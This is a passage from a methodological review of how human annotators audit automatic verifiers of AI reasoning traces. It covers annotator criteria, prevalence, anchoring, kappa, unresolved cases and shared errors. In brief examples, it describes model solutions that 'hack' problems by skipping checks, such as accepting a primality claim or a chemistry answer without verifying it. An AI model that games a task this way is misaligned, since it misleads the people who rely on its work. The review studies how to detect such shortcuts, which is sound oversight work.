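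Gold items solve the problem if they include both sound and flawed traces. Jin and colleagues list a variant of the method that uses such control questions. The auditor fixes Tᵢ at 1 for known flawed items and at 0 for known sound ones, and estimates the rest as before. Bourigault's gold set could be used to estimate the two specificities but neither sensitivity.

Small gold sets make the weights unstable. The lenient annotator's factor of 8 depends on a false-alarm rate of 5%, or two to three mistakes on 50 sound items. With one mistake the estimated factor would be 20, and with four it would be 5.

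The method also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of one another, given the true label. Subtle flaws violate this assumption because annotators tend to miss the same ones. When they do, the method treats their agreement as strong evidence that the trace is sound and overestimates their accuracy.

### Reporting results with and without exclusions

An auditor can also calculate each result twice, once with all the annotators and once with only those who passed. If the verifier's F1 for a label is above 0.70 both times, the choice of pass mark does not change how the protocol classifies that label. If F1 is above 0.70 in one calculation and below it in the other, readers should know that the classification depends on one person's labels.

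The 2018 literature-screening study shows how to keep this option open. The researchers admitted workers without test questions and collected all their labels. They could then simulate tests of different lengths by dropping everyone who made a mistake on the first few items.

If both annotators read every trace, the auditor can, with almost no extra work, report the verifier's precision and recall separately for each annotator, alongside that annotator's scores on sound and flawed gold items. The auditor should also release any excluded annotator's labels, marked as excluded, so that others can try a different pass mark.

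## How the mix of items and the information shown change annotators' labels

An annotator might call the same doubtful trace sound in one batch and flawed in another, depending on the other traces in the batch or the other information on the screen. Weights correct for which traces annotators read, but not for these changes in judgment. Oversampling and gold-check items both change the mix of traces, so an auditor needs to know how much the mix affects labels.

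### The decision criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as reading X-rays, separates a person's ability to detect a problem from their readiness to report one. Each trace gives the annotator some evidence that something is wrong. Flawed traces give more on average, but some sound traces give more than some flawed ones. The annotator calls a trace flawed if the evidence exceeds a certain amount, called the decision criterion. An annotator with a higher criterion misses more flaws but raises fewer false alarms.

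Researchers calculate ability (d′, or "d-prime") and the criterion (c) from sensitivity and specificity:

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

c = ½ × [z(specificity) − z(sensitivity)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The criterion is 0 if the annotator misses flaws as often as they raise false alarms, positive if they are lenient towards traces, and negative if they are strict. The lenient annotator from the section on known-answer items, with 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity, has a d′ of 1.4 and a criterion of 0.95. The balanced annotator, with 80% for both, has a d′ of 1.7 and a criterion of 0, so the two differ much more in criterion than in ability.

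An annotator who wants to be right as often as possible should adjust the criterion to the share of flawed traces, p:

best c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Suppose a skilled annotator with a d′ of 3 reads the 200 flagged and 200 unflagged traces from the invented population. In that sample 41% of traces are flawed, so the best criterion is 0.12. In a batch that mirrored the population, with 5.9% flawed, it would be 0.92. The table shows what the auditor would estimate from the same 400 traces, correctly weighted, if the annotator used each criterion:

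| | True value | Criterion 0.12 | Criterion 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's sensitivity | – | 92% | 72% |
| Annotator's specificity | – | 95% | 99% |
| Verifier's precision | 80% | 74% | 58% |
| Miss rate among unflagged traces | 2% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Prevalence | 5.9% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Verifier's recall | 68% | 36% | 58% |

The stricter criterion gives a better estimate of precision, but the more lenient one gives better estimates of everything else. With the stricter criterion, most flaws reported in unflagged traces are false alarms, as in the earlier example of an annotator with 95% specificity.

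### Rare targets, with and without feedback

People do shift their criteria, though they don't follow the formula exactly. In Wolfe (2022), *How one block of trials influences the next*, 803 people used a phone app to judge whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The images came in blocks of 80, of which either 20% or 50% were melanomas. In some blocks, people learned after each image whether they were right.

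With feedback, people set a higher criterion for calling a lesion a melanoma when melanomas were rare, and so missed more of them. Without feedback, the average criterion was slightly lower when melanomas were rare (0.31 at 20% melanomas and 0.34 at 50%), but the difference was well within chance.

Blocks with feedback also affected the next block: people were less willing to report melanomas after a block with few of them, and more willing after a block with many. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in its first half, and it didn't measurably fade when people waited a day or more between blocks. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one. Medical training made no difference to these shifts, although only one of the doctors was a dermatologist.

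Feedback may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. Most had found that people overlook rare targets, but a 2018 study found that people broadened their idea of a target as it became rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues reproduced both results with one task in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021). They showed people dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they cut the share of dots in the blue half of the scale from 50% to 10% without telling participants. People who received feedback then called fewer borderline dots blue, while people who didn't called more of them blue.

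Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they keep answering "not blue", and compensate. People with feedback see that most of their mistakes are false alarms, since there are few blue dots to miss, and become more cautious about answering "blue". In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, the broadening disappeared among people who had first done the version with feedback, which fits Wolfe's finding that the effects of feedback last.

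Annotators' labels can also shift without feedback if they know the mix of items. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed two experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. The students received feedback only during practice, but before each block the experimenters told them what share of the cells was cancerous. They missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when these were rare. At 10% prevalence the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting removes mistakes that a minority makes but reinforces those that most people make.

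### Changing the mix of the gold items

An auditor can choose the mix of gold items, but not how common flaws are. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) varied this mix for 255 crowd workers who judged whether a shop's search results matched the query. Workers had to pass a training stage of 20 gold items, and then saw five more for every 20 ordinary results. When they got a gold item wrong, they saw the right answer and the reason for it.

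In the results that Le and colleagues used for testing, 82.67% were "not matching". They gave five groups of workers gold items with different shares of that label:

| "Not matching" among gold items | Average accuracy of individual workers |
|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% |
| 23.3% | 70.8% |
| 47.3% | 74.9% |
| 56% | 76.3% |
| 84% | 79.0% |

Individual workers did best when the gold items had nearly the same mix as the real results. But majority votes were most accurate with the most even mix, where 47.3% of gold items were "not matching" and 45.3% were "matching". Their accuracy was 87.67% with that mix and 85% with the realistic one, probably because workers trained on the realistic mix leaned towards the same common answer, so they made the same mistakes and voting couldn't remove them.

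Accuracy is a poor measure here, because someone who answered "not matching" every time would score 82.67%, more than the average worker in any group. The advantage of the even mix is also uncertain, because the published percentages are consistent with a test set of 600 results, in which 87.67% and 85% would differ by only 16 results.

Epping and colleagues ran a larger test with 290 people on the same medical app that Wolfe used. One image in three was a gold item with feedback. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the unlabelled images, but the researchers set their share of the gold items at either 20% or 50%. When the gold share was 20%, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the normal ones. When it was 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer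 together.

The design doesn't completely separate the effect of feedback from the effect of seeing more cancerous cells. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the gold items from 20% to 50% also raised their share among all the images from 20% to 30%. The prizes also depended only on answers to gold items, which gave people a reason to adapt to the mix in those items.

Some participants gave a probability that the cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. This allowed the researchers to correct their judgements afterwards:

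ln[q / (1 − q)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the stated probability and q the corrected one, and the researchers estimated α and β from the gold items. When 20% of the gold items were cancerous, combining nine yes-or-no answers still missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Correcting each person's probabilities, averaging them across nine people and then correcting the average lowered the miss rate to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. The second correction was essential, because correcting only each person's probabilities raised individuals' miss rate to around 60%.

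An auditor could ask annotators for probabilities too, but the correction needs gold items of both kinds. Bourigault's 50 sound traces couldn't provide it.

### Enriched audits and all-sound gold sets

None of these experiments used reasoning traces, so applying their results to a trace audit is an extrapolation. Annotators' criteria may shift less in a trace audit because they can check a derivation line by line, whereas people judge a cell or a coloured dot in seconds.

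Enriching an audit with flawed traces could make annotators more or less ready to report flaws. If they know that half the traces were flagged, or learn it from feedback, they will probably report flaws more readily. If they neither know the mix nor get feedback, Wolfe's results suggest little change, while Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that annotators may become slightly more lenient than with a representative sample. It is therefore safer not to tell annotators how the sample was drawn until they have finished.

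The auditor can test for a shift by randomly dividing the unflagged traces between mostly flagged and mostly unflagged batches, then comparing how often annotators call these traces flawed in each kind of batch. With 100 unflagged traces in each kind of batch, the test would detect only a large shift. Even the difference between 2.2% and 7.0% in the table above would be about 1.6 standard errors.

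Adding 50 sound gold items changes the mix much less than oversampling does. In the earlier example, it lowered the share of flawed traces from 43% to 38%, which is unlikely to affect labels much if annotators get no feedback.

Feedback on a gold set that contains only sound traces could have a much larger effect. Every correction would be for a false alarm, so annotators would learn to report fewer flaws. Bourigault's protocol doesn't mention feedback. Even without it, annotators who know they must pass 80% of a set of correct traces have a reason to accept doubtful ones.

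Training before the audit does need feedback, and Wolfe's results suggest that the effects of training could last into the audit. A practice set with equal numbers of sound and flawed traces seems a reasonable default, since both Le and colleagues and Epping and colleagues found advantages in an even mix. But medical researchers mainly want to prevent misses, whereas false alarms are at least as serious a concern in an audit of mostly sound traces.

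The auditor could in principle let the criterion vary and correct for it. This would mean using gold items of both kinds to estimate an annotator's sensitivity and specificity, then applying the Rogan–Gladen formula separately to flagged and unflagged traces. For the stricter criterion in the table, this would correct the measured miss rate of 7.0% to the true 2%. But with 50 sound gold items, the specificity estimate would have a standard error of about three percentage points, which is larger than the true miss rate.

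### Seeing the verifier's label

Bourigault's annotators did not see the verifier's output. This protects against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion one has already seen.

Showing annotators a model's suggested labels can greatly change which labels they choose. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, groups of five people labeled interview quotations by theme, with or without suggestions from GPT-4. A majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they could not see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could. GPT-4's measured F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels were the same. Annotators also agreed with each other more when they saw the suggestions, and the share of GPT-4's labels that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. High agreement between annotators who can see a suggestion is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

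The crowd workers were labelling themes that people can reasonably read in different ways, so anchoring may be weaker with physics traces. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent anchoring. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts assigned topics to paragraphs, and their average agreement with a language model (Cohen's kappa) rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its labels.

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), by contrast, concludes that a model's hints had a negligible influence on annotators. The annotators first labelled hateful posts containing images and text with the hints, then labelled 500 new posts without them. Their kappa with each other was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without. Strong anchoring would probably have raised agreement more than that. But the comparison used different posts and did not measure how often the annotators agreed with the model, which is the figure that matters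 in an audit.

Annotators can be anchored by a model's suggestions even when they edit them. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people who labelled video with a model's help accepted only 24.2% of its suggested segments unchanged. They moved the boundaries of 65% and relabelled half, but deleted none. According to the paper, they may have been adjusting the structure the model suggested instead of forming their own.

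The effort required to reject an item also affects annotators' labels. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people values that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions, and asked whether each was correct. Some participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one. They accepted more errors but rejected fewer correct values, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules of the task. Everyone saw a suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how people would have done without one.

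Bourigault's annotators faced a similar imbalance. They had to choose among nine failure labels whenever they marked a component incorrect, but had nothing more to do when they marked it correct. If they reacted like Beck and colleagues' participants, they reported somewhat fewer flaws than they noticed. An auditor can even out the effort by asking for a short note on some of the "correct" marks, or by collecting all the verdicts before asking for any failure labels.

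### Approving proposed labels in RSI-Prime

Some audits ask people to approve labels instead of producing them. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collected 350 long records of AI agents training other models. An annotation agent picked out the decisions in each record, and the language model GLM-5.3 judged the quality of each decision three times. The majority verdict became the label. Of the 90,738 labelled decisions, 92.4% were labelled high-quality and 7.6% problematic.

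For the human audit, Zheng and colleagues drew 400 of these decisions at random. Two reviewers independently read each one alongside the original messages, the proposed labels and the model's reasons for them, and accepted or rejected the labels. A third reviewer settled disagreements. The reviewers accepted 390 of the 400 quality judgements (97.5%), and agreement between the first two had a kappa of 0.87.

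The reviewers read a plausible argument for each label before judging it, so anchoring may have raised the acceptance rate. The audit had no blind comparison group, so the size of any increase is unknown.

Even without anchoring, a 97.5% acceptance rate is weak evidence of how well the model finds bad decisions. A random sample of 400 should include about 30 decisions that the model labelled problematic. If all ten rejected judgements were among those 30, the precision of the "problematic" label would be 67%. If all ten were instead problematic decisions labelled high-quality, precision would be 100% but recall would be 75%. The paper doesn't report acceptance separately for the two labels.

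Reviewers also couldn't find decisions that the agent had missed, because the sample contained only decisions it had identified. Zheng and colleagues state that the audit does not estimate how often the agent missed a decision. To measure this, reviewers would have to read stretches of the original records and mark the decisions themselves.

Blind labelling takes longer than approval, which is a sensible way to check whether a model's stated reasons are sound. An auditor who wants both blind labels and a check of the reasons can have annotators commit to their own label first, then show them the verifier's label and reasons and record any change separately. The auditor should score the verifier against the first label.

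### The reference answer and the model's name

Bourigault's annotators saw the reference answer beside each trace. Seeing it helps annotators catch traces with wrong answers, but Bourigault's main claim is about traces with correct answers.

Yeadon and colleagues measured how seeing the correct answer affected the eight language models they tested as verifiers. With the answer, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed traces that ended in a wrong answer. They caught eight points fewer of the 24 traces that contained an error but reached the right answer, with an interval from 20 points fewer to three points more. The prompt had warned the models that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning.

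In a second experiment, with seven of the models, the researchers kept the traces the same and changed the reference answer. When the reference answer matched a flawed trace's wrong answer, the share of flawed traces the models flagged was 66 points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. When sound traces came with a false reference answer, the share flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models identified the error as a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

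Yeadon and colleagues did not run this experiment on people, but they warn that their human-reviewed labels may miss subtle errors in traces with correct answers, because the reviewers could see the reference answer. If Bourigault's annotators were affected in the same way, they would have passed some invalid traces with correct answers. Where the verifier correctly flagged those traces, its flags would count as false alarms, so its measured precision would be too low. Claude Sonnet 4, the language model in Bourigault's verifier, could also receive the reference answer, so the verifier and the annotators may have missed some of the same flaws.

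Withholding the answer also has drawbacks, because even experts may need a reference solution for hard problems, as the ProcessBench annotators did. But reference answers can be wrong too. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 physics questions they examined closely had incorrect or unphysical reference answers.

As a compromise, auditors can ask annotators for a verdict without the answer, then reveal the answer and let them revise the verdict. When Yeadon and colleagues did this, the models newly flagged 94% of the wrong-answer traces they had first passed, but only 18% of the traces with a hidden error and a correct answer. If auditors keep both verdicts from each annotator, readers can see how much the labels depend on the answer.

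The model's name is easier to withhold, because annotators don't need it. Bourigault's protocol doesn't specify whether they saw it. An annotator who expects Claude Opus 4.7 to outperform a small Qwen model might read its traces more generously, distorting a comparison between the two. This is also an inference, but Beck and colleagues found that people with a favourable view of AI missed more of its errors, so beliefs about a text's source may well affect how carefully people check it. Bourigault's fixed trace format probably hid some of the stylistic differences that could identify a model.

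### Fatigue and item order

Reading traces is tiring. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked about 8,800 actions and claims in 20 records of AI research agents, and each pass took 25 to 50 hours. Under Bourigault's limit of two hours per session, a pass would take 13 to 25 sessions. The limit is sensible, but neither paper measured whether accuracy fell over time.

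Speed alone is an unreliable sign of fatigue. Beck and colleagues' participants averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, but time spent barely correlated with accuracy. They may have sped up because they had learned the task.

Order can matter even in a short session. Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, gave crowd workers 30 documents each and asked which were relevant to a topic. When only three were relevant, precision was highest if those three came first and lowest if they came last. Workers who started with the 27 irrelevant documents called many of them relevant, much as people judging colors without feedback began to call more of them blue. When half the documents were relevant, order made no significant difference. Each arrangement had only 20 workers.

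An auditor should shuffle the traces instead of grouping them by model or predicted label, and give each annotator a different order. If two annotators read the traces in the same order and both grow careless towards the end, they will miss flaws in the same traces. Their labels will still agree, so the agreement rate won't reveal the missed flaws. For the MisleadQA audit, Wang and colleagues used hashes to select the sample and to set each annotator's order. They gave each annotator only 50 questions, and every pair of annotators shared ten.

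A random order also lets the auditor check for drift, because the share of flawed traces should be about the same at the start and the end. If an annotator calls 40% of the first 100 traces flawed and 25% of the last 100, the difference is just over two standard errors, which is enough to justify having someone reread part of the last batch.

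## Agreement, ambiguous cases and errors in the human labels

Even with a sensible mix of traces and a shuffled order, two annotators will label some traces differently. Researchers usually use Cohen's kappa to summarise how often the annotators agree. A high kappa shows that they gave the same labels more often than chance would predict, not that the labels are correct. Kappa also depends on which traces they read.

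### Cohen's kappa when flaws are common and when they are rare

Suppose two annotators each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and make their mistakes independently. They read 400 traces, half of them flawed, and on average produce these counts:

| | B: flawed | B: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flawed | 164 | 36 | 200 |
| A: sound | 36 | 164 | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

They agree on 328 traces, or 82%. Each annotator called half the traces flawed, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, which gives

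kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

The same two people then read another 400 traces, of which only 20 are flawed:

| | B: flawed | B: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flawed | 20 | 36 | 56 |
| A: sound | 36 | 308 | 344 |
| Total | 56 | 344 | 400 |

They again agree on 328 traces. But each now calls 14% of traces flawed, so chance agreement is 0.14² + 0.86² = 76%, and kappa falls to (0.82 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.25.

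The annotators are exactly as accurate as before. But of the 56 traces that each calls flawed, 38 are false alarms, and two people who make independent mistakes seldom raise the same false alarm. For two annotators with the same error rates and independent mistakes, the general formula is

kappa = p(1 − p) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / [q(1 − q)]

where p is the true share of flawed traces and q is the share that each annotator calls flawed.

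A kappa from an audit enriched with flagged traces therefore describes only that sample, unless the auditor weights the traces before calculating it. It also helps to report how often, when one annotator labels a trace "flawed", the other does too. This share is 82% in the first table and 36% in the second, which shows more directly than kappa that "flawed" labels are much less dependable when flaws are rare.

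### How often people agree about reasoning

Sometimes a reader can judge a trace only by redoing the work. One model-generated mathematics solution that Ren and colleagues audited contained the claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. The expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23 × 23 × 1,867, while the early version of the verifier accepted the claim without checking it.

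Chemistry solutions can require just as much checking. A model had to identify a thallium salt from its percentage of metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that the percentage was 81%, and stopped. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model never ruled out the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). A reader has to think of the other salts and calculate their percentages to notice the omission.

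The early verifier's agreement with the experts varied widely by subject. Its kappa was 0.62 in mathematics (95% interval 0.47 to 0.76), 0.37 in physics (0.16 to 0.56) and 0.16 in chemistry (−0.04 to 0.36). The chemistry result is compatible with no agreement beyond chance. Differences in hack rates between subjects explain only a small part of this variation. If the verifier had been as accurate in physics as in mathematics, its kappa in physics would still have been about 0.55.

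Ren and colleagues mainly blame the verifier, because a model cannot judge chemistry that it cannot do. That is plausible, but only one expert labelled each solution, so it is unknown how well two chemists would have agreed. The experts marked some cases as borderline, and about 3% of the problems had a wrong reference answer or impossible conditions. Naming the kind of hack was harder than spotting one. On the 67 solutions that both the verifier and the expert called hacks, they chose the same category only 48% of the time (kappa 0.21).

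A second audit also measured agreement between people. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) studied why models fail to answer questions from documents they have been given. A set of rules classifies each failure by comparing the passages the model cited with the passages it needed. The failure is called "localization" if the model cited none of the needed passages, and "integration" if it cited the right passages but still answered wrongly, meaning it did not combine the evidence.

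Two annotators, one of them Xia, labelled 300 failed answers without seeing the rules' labels or each other's. They agreed on 213, or 71% (kappa 0.59). After blind adjudication of the other 87, the rules' labels matched the final human labels in 154 cases, or 51% (kappa 0.36). Unlike Adeniji and colleagues' detector, the rules did clearly worse than a second person, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from faults in the rules.

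The rules did worst on integration. They assigned 74 of the 300 failures to this category, but only 16 had that label after adjudication, so the rules' precision was at most 22%. Xia concludes that the automatic labels are suitable for describing broad patterns but not for explaining individual failures. For integration, even the broad pattern is doubtful, since the rules put 25% of the sample in this category and people put 5%. In one of Xia's experiments, the rules attribute 52.5% of a model's results to integration failures, which is probably far too high.

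The format of a trace also affects how accurately readers find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed traces in six formats to 50 people recruited through university classes. GPT-5 wrote the traces, which averaged about four steps and covered simple arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles. Some contained one planted error. People located the error 95.5% of the time when the trace was a plain sequence of steps, but only 52.2% of the time when the model first applied a general template and then filled it in. False alarms on correct traces ranged from 7.7% for the plain format to 20.8% for one that split the problem into subproblems.

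These percentages rest on few judgements. The two location rates match 21 of 22 and 12 of 23, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The two false-alarm rates match 2 of 26 and 5 of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants' preferences were a poor guide to how well they located errors, since their favourite format overall starts with an explicit plan, and they located only 57.1% of the errors in that format.

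Lim and colleagues also asked which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement was low in every format, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that allows any number of labellers) between 0.11 and 0.37. Alpha was only 0.30 for the plain format, even though nearly everyone found the planted error in it. People can evidently agree that a step is wrong while disagreeing about which steps matter, so low agreement on one question doesn't make their answers to another unreliable. Bourigault's four-part traces are also a structured format. The experiment didn't test them, but it gives some reason to check whether annotators find errors in them as easily as in ordinary prose.

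### Two cut-offs and a single published kappa

Bourigault gives no reason for the protocol's two minimums for primary evidence, an F1 of 0.70 and a kappa of 0.65. The paper also doesn't specify whether the kappa measures agreement between the two annotators or between the verifier and the annotators.

If the rule refers to the verifier, an uncommon label that passes the F1 test will nearly always pass the kappa test too. For example, if the verifier and the annotators each apply a label to 40 of 350 traces and the F1 is exactly 0.70, their kappa is 0.66.

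A minimum kappa between annotators for each label would be a useful separate requirement, because it would show whether people can apply the label consistently. But Bourigault publishes only an overall kappa, 0.72, so readers can't tell whether any label meets the minimum. Agreement may well have varied between labels. Bourigault attributes the verifier's low score on unit/scale errors to ambiguous sign conventions, which probably divided the annotators too. Xia's overall kappa of 0.59 likewise covered a category, integration, that one annotator used 30 times and the other 18.

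It is also unclear whether the single kappa of 0.72 measures agreement on which components were incorrect or on which failure labels applied. In the physics pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed twice as often on whether a trace had an error as on where the first error was. If the 0.72 measures agreement on whether components were incorrect, agreement on the failure labels could be much lower.

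Sampling error makes the cut-offs harder still to apply. An approximate standard error for kappa is

standard error = √[observed × (1 − observed) / n] / (1 − chance)

When each annotator calls about 43% of 350 traces flawed, a kappa of 0.72 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.79. Even the overall kappa is thus barely distinguishable from the minimum. For a single label that each annotator gives to 35 traces, the same kappa would have an interval of 0.59 to 0.85.

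The uncertainty in F1 depends on how many traces received the label from the verifier, the annotators or both. Traces that neither gave the label don't enter the calculation. If J is the share of these traces on which both gave the label, then

F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

An auditor can therefore calculate a Wilson interval for J and convert its two ends. Bourigault doesn't publish the counts, so the table shows the 95% intervals for three possible ones:

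| Label | Published F1 | 30 traces | 60 traces | 120 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.91 | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.84 to 0.95 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| State | 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.91 | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.76 to 0.87 |
| Transition | 0.78 | 0.63 to 0.88 | 0.68 to 0.86 | 0.71 to 0.84 |
| Unit/scale | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.81 | 0.56 to 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.75 |

Faithfulness clears 0.70 with any of these counts. Transition needs about 120 traces to do so, a lot for an audit of 350 with nine labels. With 60 traces, the data would be consistent with a world in which unit/scale should pass and transition should fail. Clustering and unequal weights would widen the intervals further.

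F1 may also be the wrong measure for the claim an auditor wants to make. If the claim is about how common a flaw is, the important ratio is

verifier's count / true count = recall / precision

A label with an F1 of 0.70 could have a precision of 54% and a recall of 100%, in which case the verifier's count is 86% too high. If the two figures are swapped, the count is 46% too low. By Bourigault's published figures, the verifier undercounts unit/scale errors by 11% and state errors by 7%, a small difference for two labels on opposite sides of the cut-off.

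An auditor could instead derive the limit from the claim. If a paper will report the frequency of each flaw, the auditor might require the verifier's count to be within 10% of the weighted human count. If a program will discard every flagged trace, a minimum precision makes more sense. Either way, readers could see which error the limit is meant to prevent, and the auditor could apply the limit to the end of the interval instead of the point estimate.

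### Unresolved cases

Annotators can't settle every disagreement. Bourigault leaves the unresolved cases out of the main figures and doesn't report how many there were.

Leaving them out usually improves the verifier's score, because traces that divide people tend to be hard for programs too. Suppose 30 of 350 traces are unresolved. On the other 320, the verifier correctly flags 105 flawed traces, wrongly flags 20 sound ones and misses 30 flawed ones. Its precision is 84%, its recall is 78% and its F1 is 0.81, as in the published results. It flagged 18 of the 30 unresolved traces. The auditor can bound the effect by counting every unresolved trace first in the verifier's favour and then against it:

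| Treatment of the 30 traces | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 84% | 78% | 0.81 |
| Verifier right on all | 86% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Verifier right on half | 80% | 76% | 0.78 |
| Verifier wrong on all | 73% | 71% | 0.72 |

With more than 40 unresolved traces, the lowest possible F1 would drop below 0.70. Unresolved traces affect the F1 for a single label more. If an F1 of 0.78 for transition errors were based on 60 traces, 11 unresolved ones could lower it to the cut-off.

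The bounds are sometimes narrow. The published counts for Ren and colleagues' panel cover 293 of the 300 solutions. The panel's F1 of 0.64 could only have ranged from 0.61 to 0.66, whatever the right labels for the other seven.

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a score can rise when researchers drop disputed cases. The benchmark tests whether models that apply written rules, such as contract clauses, to a case state all the required grounds for their decision. The researchers trained a scoring model to tell complete explanations from incomplete ones and tested it on 720 responses that experts had labelled. It ranked a complete explanation above an incomplete one 78.2% of the time. When the researchers kept only the 627 responses on which the experts matched the automatic labels, the same model's score rose to 82.5%. Dropping cases on which two people disagree might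 have a smaller effect, because this scoring model had learned from the automatic labels.

Zhao and colleagues treat the 720-response result as the main one. They also used bounds elsewhere in the study, for 51 responses that they had regenerated because of formatting faults. Because the originals were unavailable, they assigned them labels that minimized the share of incomplete explanations, then labels that maximized it. The problem they were reporting persisted in both cases.

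A verifier that abstains creates a second group of missing cases. Bourigault's verifier abstained on 7.2% of traces, mainly where the problem didn't specify friction or elasticity. People would probably find many of the same traces ambiguous. If the published F1 leaves out both groups, it measures the verifier's accuracy only on well-specified problems.

When annotators settle disagreements by discussion, the more confident one may prevail whether or not they are right. Xia's blind adjudication and Zhao and colleagues' majority vote of three independent reviewers both avoid this. An auditor who can afford only two annotators should keep their labels from before the discussion and report the verifier's results against each annotator's original set. If the verifier scores much better against the discussed labels than against either original set, the auditor should tell readers that the discussion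 produced the improvement.

### What wrong human labels do to the results

Annotators also make mistakes on cases that neither of them finds ambiguous. The formula for the share of traces a verifier flags also gives the share that an annotator calls flawed:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If the annotator's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the verifier flagged the trace, this applies separately to flagged and unflagged traces. Take the lenient annotator from the section on known-answer items, with 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If 80% of the flagged traces are truly flawed, this annotator will confirm

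0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.33

or 33% of the flags. A verifier with a precision of 80% will look as if most of its flags were wrong. Among unflagged traces, a true miss rate of 2% will appear as 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 5.7%. In the invented population of 500 flagged and 9,500 unflagged traces, measured recall drops from 68% to 23%. Both errors make the verifier look worse than it is.

A Rogan–Gladen correction would recover the true 80%, but only with good estimates of the annotator's error rates. If the auditor estimated the annotator's sensitivity at 50%, the corrected precision would be 62%.

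Double labelling reveals mistakes that annotators make independently, but not those they share. Suppose 160 of 400 traces are flawed, and 48 of these look sound to both annotators because their flaws are subtle. Each annotator has a 95% chance of flagging each of the other 112 flawed traces, and a 5% chance of flagging each trace that looks sound. Each will then catch only 68% of the flawed traces, but their kappa will be about 0.77, the same as for two annotators who make independent mistakes and are about 94% accurate on both sound and flawed traces.

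The two language models that Ren and colleagues used as judges agreed with each other more than with the experts. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 judged 300 solutions independently and had a kappa of 0.81 with each other. Against the experts' labels on the 180 solutions used for development, their kappas were only 0.53 and 0.52. The comparison is rough because the samples may have contained different shares of hacks, but the first figure alone would have made the judges seem much more reliable than they were.

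Mistakes that the annotators share with the verifier have the opposite effect from independent ones, because they make the verifier look better. Suppose 400 of 1,000 traces are flawed. The verifier flags 300 traces, of which 252 are flawed and 48 are sound. It misses 148 flaws. The annotators recognise 28 of those but overlook the other 120. They also wrongly reject 24 of the 48 sound traces that the verifier flagged, perhaps because the solutions use an unfamiliar but valid method:

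| Measure | True value | Measured against the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 84% | 92% |
| Recall | 63% | 91% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Miss rate among unflagged traces | 21% | 4% |

An auditor who saw the right-hand column would probably treat unflagged traces as safe, although one in five of them is flawed. Reading more traces would make the figures more precise without correcting the error in them.

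An audit can contain both kinds of mistake, so an auditor who knows only that the annotators are imperfect can't tell whether the verifier's measured scores are too high or too low. Shared mistakes are most likely when the annotators and the verifier have the same information and judge it similarly, as when both accept a claimed check because the text sounds thorough. An auditor can reduce shared mistakes by having someone solve a subsample of the problems from scratch before reading the traces, or by recomputing the numerical steps with a separate program. Ren and colleagues' expert avoided the verifier's mistake about the prime number by doing the division.

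### Replacing the automatic labels with human ones

Recalculating a published result with human labels directly tests whether label errors affect it. Zhao and colleagues did this for their main finding, the share of correct decisions whose stated grounds were incomplete. To produce the automatic labels, a language model extracted the claims in each response, and a program compared them with a list of required grounds.

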